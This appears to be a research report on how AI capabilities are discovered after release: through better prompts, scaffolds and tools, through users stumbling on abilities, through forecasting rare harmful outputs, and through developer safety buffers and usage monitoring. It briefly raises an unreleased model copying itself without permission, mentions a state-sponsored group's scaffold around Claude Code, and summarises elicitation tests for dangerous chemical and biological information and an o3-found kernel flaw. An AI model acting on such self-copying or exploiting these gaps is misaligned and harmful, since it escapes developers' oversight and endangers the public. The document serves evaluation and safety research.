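Evaluators who start when the developer's staff do would have more time to build new tests and could examine risks that arise before release. METR notes that a company could use an unreleased model to automate AI research, and that a model could start copying itself without permission before it is released.

Developers have good reasons to be cautious about outside access, since an early model may reveal trade secrets and a version without safeguards is dangerous if misused. RUSI (2026), a British defence and security institute, treats such access as both a security problem to manage and a way to strengthen assessments. METR itself considers it reasonable for companies to check reports for sensitive material.

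These concerns affect how developers give access more than when they give it. A developer that plans to give an evaluator the model under a confidentiality agreement two weeks before release could do so two weeks earlier under the same agreement, with some extra exposure but no new kind of risk. White-box access is harder to arrange because outsiders must either work on the company's computers or receive a copy of the weights. Working on the company's premises avoids sending the weights elsewhere, and METR has already worked inside Anthropic on a different question.

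With earlier access, evaluators would be testing a model that is still changing. METR's and AISI's first results on Mythos Preview were out of date by the time they appeared. Evaluators would need to test once when internal use begins and again on the final version, adding work for organisations already short of capacity. As of May 2026, METR had no time horizons for Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 or GPT-5.5. More money would help, and the amounts are small for this industry. In its *Progress Report* (2025) for September to November, METR said that each of its three main lines of work could use about $5 million in 2026.

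## Capabilities found after release through better prompts and tools

An evaluator with a week or two can try only a few ways of running a model. After release, thousands of people try others, and some get results that neither the developer nor its evaluators saw. Goemans, Altman and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, call such improvements "non-model gains" because they don't depend on advances in the underlying model. The team, most of whom work at Google DeepMind, concedes that developers can't predict every way people will use their models.

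### How an unchanged model gains ability

The easiest method is to change the prompt. A user can put a few solved problems before the new one, and the model continues the pattern. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023) reviewed published results for this and many other techniques in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*. On SuperGLUE, a set of language-understanding tests, a 6.7-billion-parameter GPT-3 model given solved examples did better than the 175-billion-parameter version without them. On two other tests, the examples helped only about as much as doubling the model's size.

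Tools make up for things a language model does badly, such as exact arithmetic. Toolformer, a model with 6.7 billion parameters, learned to use a calculator, a search engine, a question-answering system, a calendar and a translator. It then beat the largest GPT-3 on tests of facts, mathematics and dates. Having a translator didn't noticeably improve its translations.

Users can also run a model many times and keep either the most common answer or the one chosen by a verifier, a model fine-tuned to judge whether a solution is right. With a verifier choosing among 100 attempts, a 6-billion-parameter GPT-3 model beat a 175-billion-parameter one at mathematics word problems. Like larger token budgets, repeated attempts help most on tasks whose answers are easy to check.

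Scaffolding can also divide work among copies of a model, with some planning, others proposing actions and others rating the proposals. An agent called LATS explored a branching tree of possible steps, tested its code and reflected on its failures. GPT-3.5 with LATS outscored GPT-4 with an ordinary prompt on HumanEval, a set of short programming problems, though each answer took about 80 times as much computation.

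Light fine-tuning changes a model's weights but takes little computation. In one experiment, models wrote programming puzzles and solutions, ran the solutions and trained on those that worked. This used about 0.04% of the original training computation and helped the smallest model more than a 22-fold increase in size would have.

It is often unclear whether fine-tuning has drawn out an ability or created one. *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training* (2026) separates training that raises the likelihood of behaviours the model could already reach from training that adds new ones. Good enough demonstrations can add new behaviours, while reinforcement learning that keeps a model close to its original behaviour may only amplify existing ones. The discovery delay starts at the end of the original training if the ability already existed, and with the fine-tuning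 if it did not.

A tester who gets several of these choices slightly wrong can miss much of a model's ability. Gringras and Salahshoor give the example of nine settings that each reduce a model's performance to 95% of what it could be. If the losses are independent, the model performs at 63% of its full ability, or at 39% if each setting reduces performance to 90%. Real settings interact, so this calculation is only a rough guide to the size of an elicitation gap.

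### How people found step-by-step reasoning

OpenAI's paper on GPT-3 reported that the model failed at most multiplication problems. According to Gwern's *NN Inner Monologue*, early users of OpenAI's programming interface and players of AI Dungeon, a text-adventure game that ran on GPT-3, found a way around this in July 2020. They wrote a fictional dialogue in which a character worked through an arithmetic problem one step at a time, and the model could then solve it.

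Getting GPT-3 to write out its steps works because the model does a fixed amount of computation for each token and has no separate memory for intermediate results. It must do the whole calculation in one go if it has to answer at once, but writing down the steps lets it use its own output as working memory. Gwern speculates that models don't do this unprompted because people rarely show their working in the text that models learn from.

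Breaking a problem into easier steps also makes each step more reliable. As in any long task, these gains compound. Raising the reliability of each step from 90% to 99% raises the chance of completing five steps from 59% to 95%. Smaller models make too many mistakes at each step to benefit much, so people who had tried the same prompt on GPT-2 would probably have learned nothing from it.

Early demonstrations were hard to interpret. In the post *You can probably amplify GPT3 directly*, a hobbyist got GPT-3 to plan how to add up a list of numbers, then used one session to pick out the next number and another to keep the total. The right prompts were difficult to find, and the hobbyist nearly gave up several times. One reader who tried similar prompts got increasingly confused answers. Another warned that people would be drawn to examples that hid how much of the work the human was doing.

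Academic measurements came later. Davidson and colleagues mention a 2021 study in which models wrote intermediate results on a "scratchpad". In January 2022, Jason Wei and other researchers at Google described chain-of-thought prompting, which puts a few worked solutions in the prompt. In the finished paper, the largest PaLM model's score on GSM8K, a set of math word problems, rose from 18% to 57% with this method.

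In May 2022, Takeshi Kojima and colleagues found that the prompt didn't need worked examples. They added "Let's think step by step" before each answer, according to their abstract, quoted in *Impact of 'Let's think step by step' is all you need*. This raised the accuracy of an InstructGPT model, which OpenAI had trained to follow instructions, from 10.4% to 40.7% on GSM8K and from 17.7% to 78.7% on MultiArith, a set of easier problems.

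The delay can be anything from nothing to two years, depending on the model and the event:

| Model taken as the start | Event taken as the end | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3, May 28, 2020 | Hobbyists notice the effect, July 2020 | 34 to 64 days |
| GPT-3 | Google researchers publish measurements, January 2022 | About 20 months |
| GPT-3 | Kojima and colleagues publish the single sentence, May 2022 | About 24 months |
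| InstructGPT model, early 2022 | Kojima and colleagues publish the single sentence, May 2022 | Under 5 months |
| PaLM, April 2022 | Google researchers had already published the technique | None |

Hobbyists noticed the effect within about two months, so Matuschak's remark that the discovery came long after GPT-3's development is true only of the best-known measurements. Another 18 months passed before a major paper measured the effect. Some of that delay may have been unavoidable, since models had to become good enough for the technique to be widely useful. But OpenAI could have tested the effect itself in the summer of 2020 if someone there had taken the forum posts seriously.

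### Measuring a technique in training computation

Davidson and colleagues compare techniques across different tests by converting each improvement into the extra training computation that would have produced it. They call this the compute-equivalent gain. To find it, a researcher measures the score of a model trained with computation C, with and without the technique, then estimates C′, the computation needed to reach the higher score by training alone. The gain is C′ divided by C.

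Estimating C′ usually requires assuming how scores rise with computation. Suppose each tenfold increase in training computation adds 10 points to a test score, and a technique adds 7. The gain is 10^(7/10), or about fivefold. If a developer's training computation grew fourfold a year, that gain would equal about 14 months of growth.

Davidson and colleagues did the same calculation for a verifier trained on human judgements of each reasoning step, not just the final answer. The verifier added about 8 points on a mathematics test. A 200-fold increase in training computation had added 20 points, so the verifier's gain was equivalent to increasing training computation by a factor of 200^(8/20), or about 8.

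Most of the other estimates are lower limits rather than values from a fitted curve. For example, Toolformer beat the largest GPT-3 model, which had used about 20 times as much training computation. On those tests, adding tools therefore helped at least as much as using about 20 times more training computation would have.

| Technique | Test | Compute-equivalent gain | Extra training, as a share of the original | Computation per answer |
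|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worked examples in the prompt | SuperGLUE | More than 26 | None | 5 to 50 times as much |
| Step-by-step prompting | GSM8K | About 9 | None | Up to 10 times as much |
| Toolformer's tools | Facts, mathematics and dates | More than 20 | 0.1% | About the same |
| Verifier choosing among 100 answers | Mathematics word problems | More than 26 | 0.05% | 200 times as much |
| LATS agent | HumanEval | More than 10 | None | About 80 times as much |

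Davidson and colleagues found in 2023 that most of the techniques they reviewed were worth more than a fivefold increase in training compute on some test, and many were worth more than a twentyfold increase. Fine-tuning typically cost less than 1% of the original training. Developers have since built several of the techniques into ordinary training, so a current model already has much of the benefit when testers first see it. Even in 2023, they found that step-by-step prompting produced smaller gains in more recent models.

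The measure also becomes misleadingly large when more training hardly helps. If tenfold computation added only 1 point in the example above, the same 7-point technique would count as a ten-million-fold gain. This probably happened with Minerva, a Google model fine-tuned on scientific papers. A fitted curve gave a 1.2-million-fold gain from fine-tuning and majority voting on one mathematics test, which Davidson and colleagues considered implausible. They ran no experiments themselves, and researchers who invent a technique may have chosen tests on which it does well.

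Researchers also can't calculate a gain for a task that the model can't attempt on its own, such as running a chemistry experiment with laboratory robots. *Forecasting future gains due to post-training enhancements*, a later attempt to extrapolate these gains, concluded that there wasn't enough data. It called for experiments that measure how well techniques combine and experiments that use tests of dangerous abilities.

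### Gains on recent models

Changing the scaffold can still nearly double a strong model's score. CORE-Bench gives a model the code and data from a published scientific paper and asks it to reproduce the results. In late November 2025, the group that runs the benchmark reported that Claude Opus 4.5 scored 42% with its standard scaffold, CORE-Agent. Nicholas Carlini, a security researcher at Anthropic, then ran the model in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding scaffold. The model scored 78%, and 95% after the group corrected grading errors, as Sayash Kapoor explained in *CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)* (2025). According to the public leaderboard, *CORE-Bench Hard*, the Claude Code run also cost less, at $87 compared with at least $153 for CORE-Agent.

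The same scaffold change raised Sonnet 4's score from 33% to 47% and Sonnet 4.5's from 44% to 62%, but it lowered Opus 4.1's from 51% to 42%. Kapoor wasn't sure why. Anthropic might have tuned its newer models to work well in Claude Code, or CORE-Agent's detailed instructions might have helped weaker models and hindered stronger ones.

Later results don't fit either explanation neatly. Nadgir, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Life After Benchmark Saturation*, ran newer models on a corrected version with 39 tasks. With CORE-Agent, Opus 4.6 solved all of them, but OpenAI's GPT-5.4 solved only 51%. With Codex, OpenAI's scaffold, GPT-5.4 solved 95% at the same reasoning effort. A tester who used only CORE-Agent would have thought GPT-5.4 was about half as good as Opus 4.6 at this work, but the two are hard to tell apart when each has a suitable scaffold.

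These examples also make it harder to say who noticed first. Carlini works for Anthropic, which made Opus 4.5, so the company may have known all along that the model could do this kind of work, in which case only outsiders had been underestimating it.

**Software engineering.** Scaffolds can also make a large difference to scores on fixing bugs. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026) lists Claude 3.7 Sonnet's scores on SWE-bench Verified, which range from 52.8% with a minimal scaffold to 63.7% with Anthropic's own, though the test settings weren't identical. *SWE Atlas* (2026) also found notable gains when models used their developers' own scaffolds, in which GPT-5.4 and Opus 4.6 explored, searched and ran code about 1.5 to 2 times as much.

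Different scaffolds may also solve different problems. *ReCreate* (2026) compared five scaffolds, all using GPT-4o, on 300 software faults. The best scaffold fixed 147, but 184 were fixed by at least one scaffold and only 52 by all five. The paper treats the difference of 37 between the best scaffold and the combined total as ability that better scaffolding could recover. Some of that difference may be luck, since five runs of the best scaffold would also have fixed more faults than one run.

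The effect looks smaller on tests that models have nearly mastered. In *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026), the choice among three scaffolds changed the overall score by only 0.9 points for GLM-5.3 and 1.7 for Kimi K3, but by 7.5 for Inkling, a weaker model. On the 51 hardest tasks, Inkling solved 21 with its worst scaffold and 32 with its best.

By contrast, METR's *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (February 2026) found no statistically significant difference between the time horizons it measured with those two scaffolds and with the general-purpose ones METR normally uses. For Opus 4.5, METR's usual scaffold was ReAct, a simple loop of acting and looking at the result. When METR repeatedly resampled its data, Claude Code beat ReAct in 50.7% of the samples. For GPT-5, Codex beat METR's usual scaffold in only 14.5%. Giving Opus 4.5 four times as many tokens in Claude Code barely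 changed its result.

One possible reason is that people normally use these products interactively. GPT-5 in Codex, for example, sometimes ended a test by offering to do more work for a user who wasn't there. Another possible reason is that METR's own scaffolds were already good. A popular or expensive scaffold doesn't necessarily reveal new capabilities, and the size of an elicitation gap depends on how well the first tester elicited the model's capabilities.

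**Olympiad mathematics.** After the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025, the website MathArena tested Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro on the six problems, choosing the best of 32 attempts at each. The model earned about 32% of the marks. Within days, Yichen Huang and Lin Yang reported solving five of the six with the same model, enough for a gold medal. They used a scaffold in which the model wrote a proof, looked for errors and revised it until it passed repeated checks.

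Each puzzle in the ARC-AGI-2 benchmark requires working out a visual rule from a few examples. Gemini 3 Pro scored 31% at $0.81 per puzzle. Poetiq, a start-up, raised the score to 54% at about $31 per puzzle by building a scaffold in which the model repeatedly revised its solutions. Goemans and colleagues cite Poetiq's work as evidence that a developer may not find the best scaffold before release.

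**Finding vulnerabilities.** *SWE-Test* (2026) measures whether a model can work out an input that makes a program reach a particular part of its code. Switching from a general-purpose scaffold to the one made by the model's developer raised Kimi-K2.6's success rate from 3.7% to 16.7% and Qwen3.7-Max's from 0% to 13.3%. A tester who used only the general-purpose scaffold would have seen no sign that Qwen3.7-Max could do any of these tasks. Kimi-K2.6 made more tool calls with the general-purpose scaffold, so its improvement didn't come simply from making more calls. *SWE-Test* cautions that two comparisons are too few to generalise from.

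Attackers can also find such gains, and they have good reason to keep them secret. Goemans and colleagues cite a complex scaffold that a Chinese state-sponsored group built around Claude Code in the autumn of 2025.

### Whether the delays are getting shorter

| Model | Release | Improvement | Public by | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 24, 2025 | CORE-Bench | December 3, 2025 | 9 days |
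| Gemini 3 Pro | November 18, 2025 | ARC-AGI-2 | December 5, 2025 | 17 days |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | June 17, 2025 (stable version) | Olympiad problems | July 21, 2025 | 34 days |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | September 2025 | CORE-Bench | December 3, 2025 | 2 to 3 months |
| Kimi-K2.6 | April 2026 | Reaching chosen code | September 2026 | About 5 months |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | May 2025 | CORE-Bench | December 3, 2025 | 6 to 7 months |

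The release date for Opus 4.5 is from Neural Intelligence's *Claude Opus 4.5*. All these delays run from release to publication, so they include the time people spent testing and writing up their results, but exclude any time the ability existed before release.

The three Claude results show how much the delay depends on when somebody happens to test the models. They became public together because Carlini ran the same scaffold on several models in the same period. By then, Sonnet 4 had been out for more than six months and Opus 4.5 for nine days. The olympiad result couldn't have come much sooner, since the problems were new that month.

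Hobbyists took 34 to 64 days to notice step-by-step reasoning in GPT-3 in 2020, when few people had access to the model. Some recent delays have been shorter and others longer, so there is no clear evidence that people now notice such gains faster, though they do seem to confirm them faster. In 2020, a striking dialogue posted on a forum was hard to compare with other results, and a major paper took another 18 months to appear. Today, someone with a better scaffold can run it on an existing benchmark and, within days, publish a score that can be compared with earlier ones.

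Short delays are also easier to observe than long ones in recent models. If a model came out two months ago, nobody can yet have discovered a surprise six months after its release. Late surprises may never come to light, because most people stop experimenting with a model once a better one appears.

New models may also make old ones more capable. In *AI4AI at Test-Time* (2026), AI models wrote scaffolds for GPT-5.4-mini, whose weights stayed fixed. The best scaffold improved its results on 3,900 test items by far more than chance could explain. GPT-5.4-mini improved somewhat with scaffolds it wrote itself, but it achieved high scores only with scaffolds written by stronger models. Scaffolds that built in the structure of the task tended to help most, so part of the improvement may come from the stronger model's understanding of the problem. The risk of misuse depends on what the combined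 system can do, which can increase each time a better model comes out.

### Safety margins and repeat tests

Davidson and colleagues proposed that developers allow for such gains with a "safety buffer", introducing protective measures at a lower level of capability than the one thought to be dangerous. Developers can also test a model again later, when people know more about how to use it.

Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, from September 2023, aimed for a sixfold buffer in "effective compute", a measure of training computation that also counts improvements in method. It required new tests after every fourfold increase in effective compute, and also every three months to catch progress in fine-tuning and tools. The October 2024 version extended the three-month interval to six months. Google DeepMind's first Frontier Safety Framework, from May 2024, aimed to test after every sixfold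 increase in effective compute and after every three months of progress in fine-tuning.

Both companies have since replaced those documents, and Anthropic published another version of its policy in February 2026. The old numbers show how developers approached the problem, but they can't be taken as current commitments.

These buffers also look small compared with measured gains. If effective compute could grow fourfold between tests, a sixfold buffer left room for only a further 1.5-fold gain from better prompts, tools and scaffolds. Most of the techniques that Davidson and colleagues reviewed gave gains equivalent to more than a fivefold increase in compute on at least one test. Many of those gains were narrow, so not all of them would have made a model more dangerous, but a single relevant one could have exceeded the remaining margin.

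Testing at fixed intervals adds a delay. If a technique appears at a random time, a developer that tests every three months will run its next test about 45 days later on average, and one that tests every six months will run it about 90 days later. The improvement in Opus 4.5's CORE-Bench score was public nine days after release. Other people can copy a published scaffold for free, so they could be using a technique for weeks before the developer's next scheduled test.

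Goemans and colleagues suggest retesting released models whenever an important new technique appears. Developers could learn about new techniques from benchmark leaderboards, GitHub, research papers and social media. The June 2026 paper presents this as something developers could do, which suggests it wasn't yet standard practice. However, the European Union's code of practice already requires some monitoring after release.

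They also think developers should estimate what a particular kind of attacker could get out of a model with a given budget and amount of time, instead of trying to establish the most it could ever do, which is less practical. Forecasts could help with gains from extra computation, which follow fairly regular trends, but gains from new scaffolds are harder to extrapolate. Some gains depend on classified data or specialised equipment, so only the governments and companies that own those resources can test for them.

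One objection is that the underlying model still limits what any scaffold can achieve. Google's Big Sleep, which in 2024 became the first AI agent to find a previously unknown software vulnerability, combined tools such as a debugger with a model at or near the frontier. Goemans and colleagues accept that testing the strongest models remains most important, but they worry that better scaffolds let more people reach a dangerous level of capability, including people using weaker models whose weights anyone can download. Once a developer has published weights, it can't take them back or restrict every copy, as it could restrict a model it hosts.

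Retesting after every promising report would also be wasteful. METR tried two scaffolds that many people expected to outperform its own and found no significant difference. A developer could first try a new technique on a few cheap tests and repeat the expensive ones only if scores changed. This approach would have worked for step-by-step prompting, which anyone with access to GPT-3 could have checked in an afternoon.

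## Capabilities first noticed by users

The people who found better prompts and scaffolds were usually experimenting on purpose, while most users just want to get something done or amuse themselves. But users are so numerous and their interests so varied that some stumble on an ability no tester thought of, like the user who got GPT-3 to make websites.

### How long a rare ability can stay unnoticed

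If a model shows an ability in a fraction p of sessions and people hold r sessions a day, an average of pr sessions a day will show it. The expected wait for the first one is therefore 1/(pr) days.

If an ability appears in one session in a million, a developer who runs 10,000 tests has about a 1% chance of seeing it (1 − 0.999999¹⁰⁰⁰⁰), assuming each test is as likely as an ordinary session to bring it out. After a release that brings a million sessions a day, the ability will appear about once a day.

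Someone also has to recognise the ability and tell other people about it. If a fraction q of the sessions that show the ability lead to a report, the expected wait becomes 1/(pqr) days. If q is 0.01, the expected wait in this example rises from one day to 100 days.

| Sessions a day | Expected wait until the ability appears | Expected wait until someone reports it |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 100 days | 27 years |
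| 1 million | 1 day | 100 days |
| 100 million | 14 minutes | 1 day |

These are averages, and the actual wait can be much longer. If sessions are independent, a wait that averages 100 days has a 10% chance of lasting more than 230 days.

An ability can be rare in two ways. The model may seldom succeed even when given the right request, in which case repeating the request will eventually reveal the ability. Or it may succeed nearly every time, but on a request that hardly anyone makes. CFG gives an example of the second kind, though it is a malfunction rather than a skill. Two researchers found that when they asked ChatGPT to repeat the term "SolidGoldMagikarp", it defined the word "distribute". The right request exposes such behavior at once, but a tester who hasn't thought of it could repeat the same 10,000 tests and learn nothing. Users help reveal both kinds of ability because they make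 more requests than testers do, and stranger ones.

### Predicting rare behaviour from a small test

A developer can partly make up for running few tests by measuring how close each one came to producing the behaviour. A model generates text partly at random, so a question that gets a safe answer once may get a dangerous one on the thousandth try. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) call the chance that a given query produces the behaviour its elicitation probability. They estimate it by sampling many answers to the same query or, with less computation, by calculating the probability the model assigns to a particular harmful answer.

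Researchers found that the highest elicitation probability in a set of queries, P, rises predictably with the number of queries, n. Specifically, −ln(−ln P) rises roughly linearly with ln n. Their method fits a line to the ten highest values in the test and extends it to larger n.

In an invented example, the worst of 100 queries has a one-in-a-million (10⁻⁶) chance of producing a dangerous answer, and the worst of 1,000 has a one-in-10,000 (10⁻⁴) chance. The exponent has shrunk by a third. If this trend continues, it will shrink by a third again with each further tenfold increase in queries, so the worst of 10,000 queries would have a chance of about one in 460, and the worst of 100,000 about one in 60. A developer that had sent only 1,000 queries would therefore have a clear warning, even though it had probably never seen a dangerous answer.

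Jones and colleagues tested this with up to 100,000 machine-written requests for information on making 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 queries to forecast the worst of 90,000, the forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 86% of the time. Across a wider range of sample sizes, the figure was 72%. The forecast was too low in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores. Forecasts that are too low are more dangerous than those that are too high, because they give a developer false confidence.

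The experiments covered at most a thousandfold increase in the number of queries, but a popular model may receive billions. The test queries and the later queries also came from the same source, whereas real users change what they ask as they learn what works. Like the methods for forecasting skills, this method works only for behaviours the developer has already thought of.

Even after identifying a behaviour, a developer may struggle to produce examples of it to study. *PosteriorBench* (2026) compares methods for efficiently generating realistic transcripts of rare behaviours, such as swearing or switching language. No training method from earlier research beat a simple baseline, which samples from the model until it finds examples of the behaviour and then fine-tunes the model on them. Because the baseline relies on finding some examples by chance, it needs a lot of sampling for the rarest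 behaviours.

### Chess on the day of release

OpenAI released gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct, a model meant to follow written instructions, on September 18, 2023. At 11:27 p.m. UTC that day, Slatton (2023) posted that it could play chess at a rating of about 1800, a good amateur level. It beat a chess program set to a strength of about 1700 and never tried an illegal move. Slatton had previously tested GPT-4, expecting a rating of about 1000, and reported that it could not play. He now thought GPT-4 had failed because of the extra training that turns a model into a chatbot.

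Four days after the release, Nicholas Carlini published a more careful check, *Playing chess with large language models* (2023). He connected the model to a chess website, where it played a few thousand moves without making an illegal one. His prompt was the record of a game in standard chess notation, and the model predicted the next move. He speculated that this worked because most games people post online are good ones.

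The model's chess ability depended heavily on the form of the request. Carlini gave it puzzles in which the pieces had reached their positions through either plausible or absurd sequences of moves. It did only half as well after the absurd ones, even though the positions were identical. Someone who described a position in ordinary English might have concluded that the model was very bad at chess.

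Users had already found part of this chess ability in an older model. The forum post *Chess as a case study in hidden capabilities in ChatGPT* argued that ChatGPT could play at a level of around 1000 with the right prompt, although popular videos showed it making repeated illegal moves. According to a later correction, the post understated what gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct could do.

OpenAI may have known more than it said. In a December 2023 paper cited by Willison (2024), the company disclosed that GPT-4's training text included chess games in this notation, but only games by players rated 1800 or higher. Someone at OpenAI had therefore selected chess games by player strength for a related model. That makes the ability less mysterious, but it doesn't show that anyone there had tried playing against gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct. Slatton's post, made within a day of the model's release, is the first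 public notice of the ability. It is not known when OpenAI first noticed it.

### Two surprises from o3

OpenAI released its reasoning model o3 on April 16, 2025. Two days later, PetaPixel's *ChatGPT Is Scary Good at Guessing the Location of a Photo* (2025) reported that users were uploading photos and asking where they were taken. Astral Codex Ten's *Testing AI's GeoGuessr Genius* describes how the journalist Kelsey Piper gave o3 a photo of a beach, and it correctly named Marina State Beach in Monterey, California.

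Users made ChatGPT's ability to locate photos famous, but OpenAI already knew about an earlier form of it. In tests described in OpenAI's *GPT-4V(ision) System Card* (2023), an earlier model could generally do no better than name the city. According to Manual do Usuário's *ChatGPT can guess the location of photos*, an example in OpenAI's own announcement of o3 seems to have started the craze. Tom's Hardware's *ChatGPT is now a potent tool for finding the locations of photos* cites TechCrunch tests in which the older GPT-4o gave the same correct answer as o3 more often than not.

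Users added evidence of how precise the models had become. In 2023, OpenAI had been partly reassured that a model that could name only the city was unlikely to reveal anyone's exact location. The beach photo shows that this reassurance no longer held for o3. PetaPixel reports that after the craze began, the company told TechCrunch that finding locations could help in emergencies and that it monitored for abuse. It is unclear whether OpenAI had measured o3's precision before the release. Via Satellite's *OpenAI Demos Geospatial Capabilities of New Reasoning Models* (2025) reports that five weeks after the release, a company representative said people were still in the "very, very early stages" of working out what these models could do.

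The second surprise took an expert to recognise. Sean Heelan, a security researcher, had been looking for flaws in ksmbd, a part of the Linux kernel that shares files over a network. In *How I used o3 to find CVE-2025-37899*, Heelan (2025) describes testing o3 on a flaw he had found himself. He gave the model about 3,300 lines of relevant code and a description of the kind of flaw to look for, but no scaffolding or tools, and ran the same request 100 times. o3 found the flaw in 8 runs, Claude 3.7 Sonnet in 3, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet in none.

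Heelan then gave o3 about 12,000 lines of code, and it found the known flaw in only one run out of 100. But the other reports included a flaw he had never seen. Two connections can share one login session, and if one logs off, the kernel frees memory that the other may still be using. An attacker could exploit this to run code inside the kernel. As far as Heelan knew, nobody had publicly described a language model finding a flaw of this kind before.

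Someone who ran the first experiment only once would have had a 92% chance of concluding that o3 couldn't find the known flaw. In the second experiment, Heelan estimated about one true report for every 50 false ones, so a person who couldn't tell them apart would have gained nothing. The new flaw also resembled the known one, and he had told the model what type to look for, so the discovery relied on his expertise as well as on o3. Heelan thought o3 would make researchers like him more productive, not replace them.

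Sean Heelan published his account of finding a Linux kernel flaw with o3 on May 22, 2025, 36 days after the model's release. He doesn't give the date he found the flaw, so the delay from release to first notice was at most 36 days. OpenAI (2025) had reported on release day that o3 was better at hacking than its earlier models but did not reach the company's "high" threshold. Given 12 attempts at each task, o3 solved 59% of professional-level hacking challenges, but it could not break into either of two simulated networks without being given part of the solution. OpenAI therefore knew that o3's hacking ability had improved, and it warned that its results were a lower bound. Still, these tests gave little indication of how useful o3 would be to an expert reading real kernel code.

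### Erdős problems and false alarms

Paul Erdős, a Hungarian mathematician who died in 1996, left more than a thousand unsolved problems. Thomas Bloom, a mathematician now at the University of Manchester, began listing them on a website in 2023 and marked each as open or solved. "Open" meant only that Bloom didn't know of a solution. This caused a lot of trouble once people began testing AI on the list.

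In October 2025, a mathematician named Sawhney asked ChatGPT about one of the open problems, and it told him that an answer had already been published. According to Scientific American, he and Mark Sellke, a mathematician who had recently joined OpenAI, then used it to find lost solutions to nine more problems and partial solutions to another 11. Sellke accurately wrote that the problems were "listed as open", but Kevin Weil, OpenAI's vice president for science, then announced that GPT-5 had solved 10 "previously unsolved" problems. eWeek's *GPT-5's Math 'Breakthrough' Gets F-Minus for Hype* reports that Bloom called this "a dramatic misrepresentation". Weil deleted his post.

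Olson (2025), in *OpenAI's 'Breakthrough' Is a Sobering Reality Check*, wrote that the model had passed off answers from the internet as its own. Sawhney's account suggests otherwise, since ChatGPT had given him the reference and Weil then presented a literature search as a mathematical breakthrough. The ability to search the literature was also useful in itself. According to Scientific American, AI tools later helped get about 100 problems marked as solved, mostly by finding old papers.

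Two months later, two hobbyists in their early twenties, Kevin Barreto and Liam Price, were giving batches of Erdős problems to GPT-5.2. Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* (2026) recounts how they learned not to tell the model that a problem was unsolved, because it made little progress when they did. On Christmas morning, Barreto posted a solution to problem 333 and said he believed it was the first that an AI had found entirely on its own. Within hours, another user pointed out that Erdős had settled the problem himself in a 1977 paper.

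By January 4, 2026, the pair had a solution to problem 728, this time from GPT-5.2 Pro. Barreto used a second AI tool to verify the proof's logic, and nobody could find an earlier proof. The mathematician Terence Tao, an active commenter on the website, considered it an increase in what AI could do. But he noted that the solution had needed some feedback after a first attempt, that people had proved similar results by similar methods, and that most earlier AI solutions had turned out to be in the literature already.

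A program can check whether a proof is valid, but not whether it is new. To check novelty, the mathematicians relied on many people who knew different parts of the literature, and on a website where they could reply quickly. Where no such community exists, a false alarm could last much longer.

False alarms also become more common as more people use a model. Suppose one session in ten million leads to a mistaken report of a major new ability. With a million sessions a day, a mistaken report arrives every ten days on average. In the earlier example, a true report arrived every 100 days, so ten of every 11 reports would be wrong. A developer or government that ignored them all would usually be right, but would also miss the true ones. Bloom now sees this problem on his own website, where people without much mathematical training post papers of 100 to 200 pages that AI has written and checked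 but no human has read.

People can also wrongly report that a model lacks an ability it has. Slatton's first report on chess was right about GPT-4 under his prompts but misleading about GPT models in general. Such mistakes may last longer than false claims that a model has an ability, because a user who reads that a model can't do something has little reason to try.

Bloom was surprised that hobbyists and students with public models were producing most of the new solutions, even though AI companies had stronger models. The companies were also searching. In January 2026, a team led by Google DeepMind reported that its search through 700 problems marked as open had found four new solutions and nine existing ones. On May 20, OpenAI announced that an internal model had disproved Erdős's conjecture on unit distances, a much more important result than problem 728. The hobbyists were first to publish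 a notable success with a public model, but the companies may have known privately that their models could do such work.

Bloom's list let anyone find a problem to try and see when the answer mattered, which raised the chance that someone would recognise and report a success. Most of the problems also belong to areas of mathematics where language models do relatively well, such as number theory and combinatorics. Bloom told Physics World that, as far as he knew, AI had done nothing interesting in category theory, a more abstract field. Models may be worse at it, or fewer people may be trying them on suitable problems.

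### What developers learn from usage records

A developer that hosts its own model can look for surprises in its usage logs. OpenAI did this before widely releasing GPT-4's vision features. It gave more than a thousand early users access for three months and examined a sample of their traffic from July and August 2023, looking especially at attempts to identify people, get medical advice and solve CAPTCHAs. It then used the findings to improve its tests. A trial like this lets a company see some of the ways the public might use a model while it can still delay the release.

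Usage records can also show a gradual change that no single user could establish. Around the start of 2026, programmers reported that coding agents had become much more useful. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) analysed about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from about 235,000 people between October 2025 and April 2026. An AI model read the transcripts and sorted them by type of work.

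| Type of work | Share of sessions, October 2025 | Share of sessions, April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Fixing broken code | 33% | 19% |
| Running and deploying software | 14% | 21% |
| Writing documents and analysing data | About 10% | About 20% |

We would expect this if the agents had improved, since people spend less time on repairs when code works the first time. Success rates rose too, both for people in software jobs and for everyone else. But the mix of users was also changing. The number of managers, salespeople and lawyers grew especially fast, and they may bring different tasks. Comparing October with April also can't show whether the change came suddenly at the turn of the year or gradually over six months.

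Anthropic could have watched these numbers change as the sessions came in, but it didn't publish them until June 16, 2026, more than five months after the turn of the year. The public therefore learned of the change sooner from programmers' reports, though the company's records were more systematic. The study doesn't give the date when Anthropic's staff first noticed the change.

The study also gives a reason to count different kinds of user separately in the waiting-time calculation. The AI model rated how much each user seemed to know about the task. Claude took about five actions in response to a typical request from a novice and about 12 for one from an expert. Novices' sessions ended with firm evidence of success, such as code passing its tests, 15% of the time, compared with 28% to 33% for users rated intermediate or higher. A thousand sessions with experts may therefore reveal more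 of what a model can do than a much larger number with novices.

Monitoring also has gaps. Anthropic left out sessions that ran without a person involved, which make up a substantial share of Claude Code use, and it couldn't see whether anyone used the finished work. Its nine categories of work would also have hidden an unexpected ability. If Claude had suddenly become good at finding flaws in operating systems, the classifier would have put those sessions in a category such as understanding existing code.

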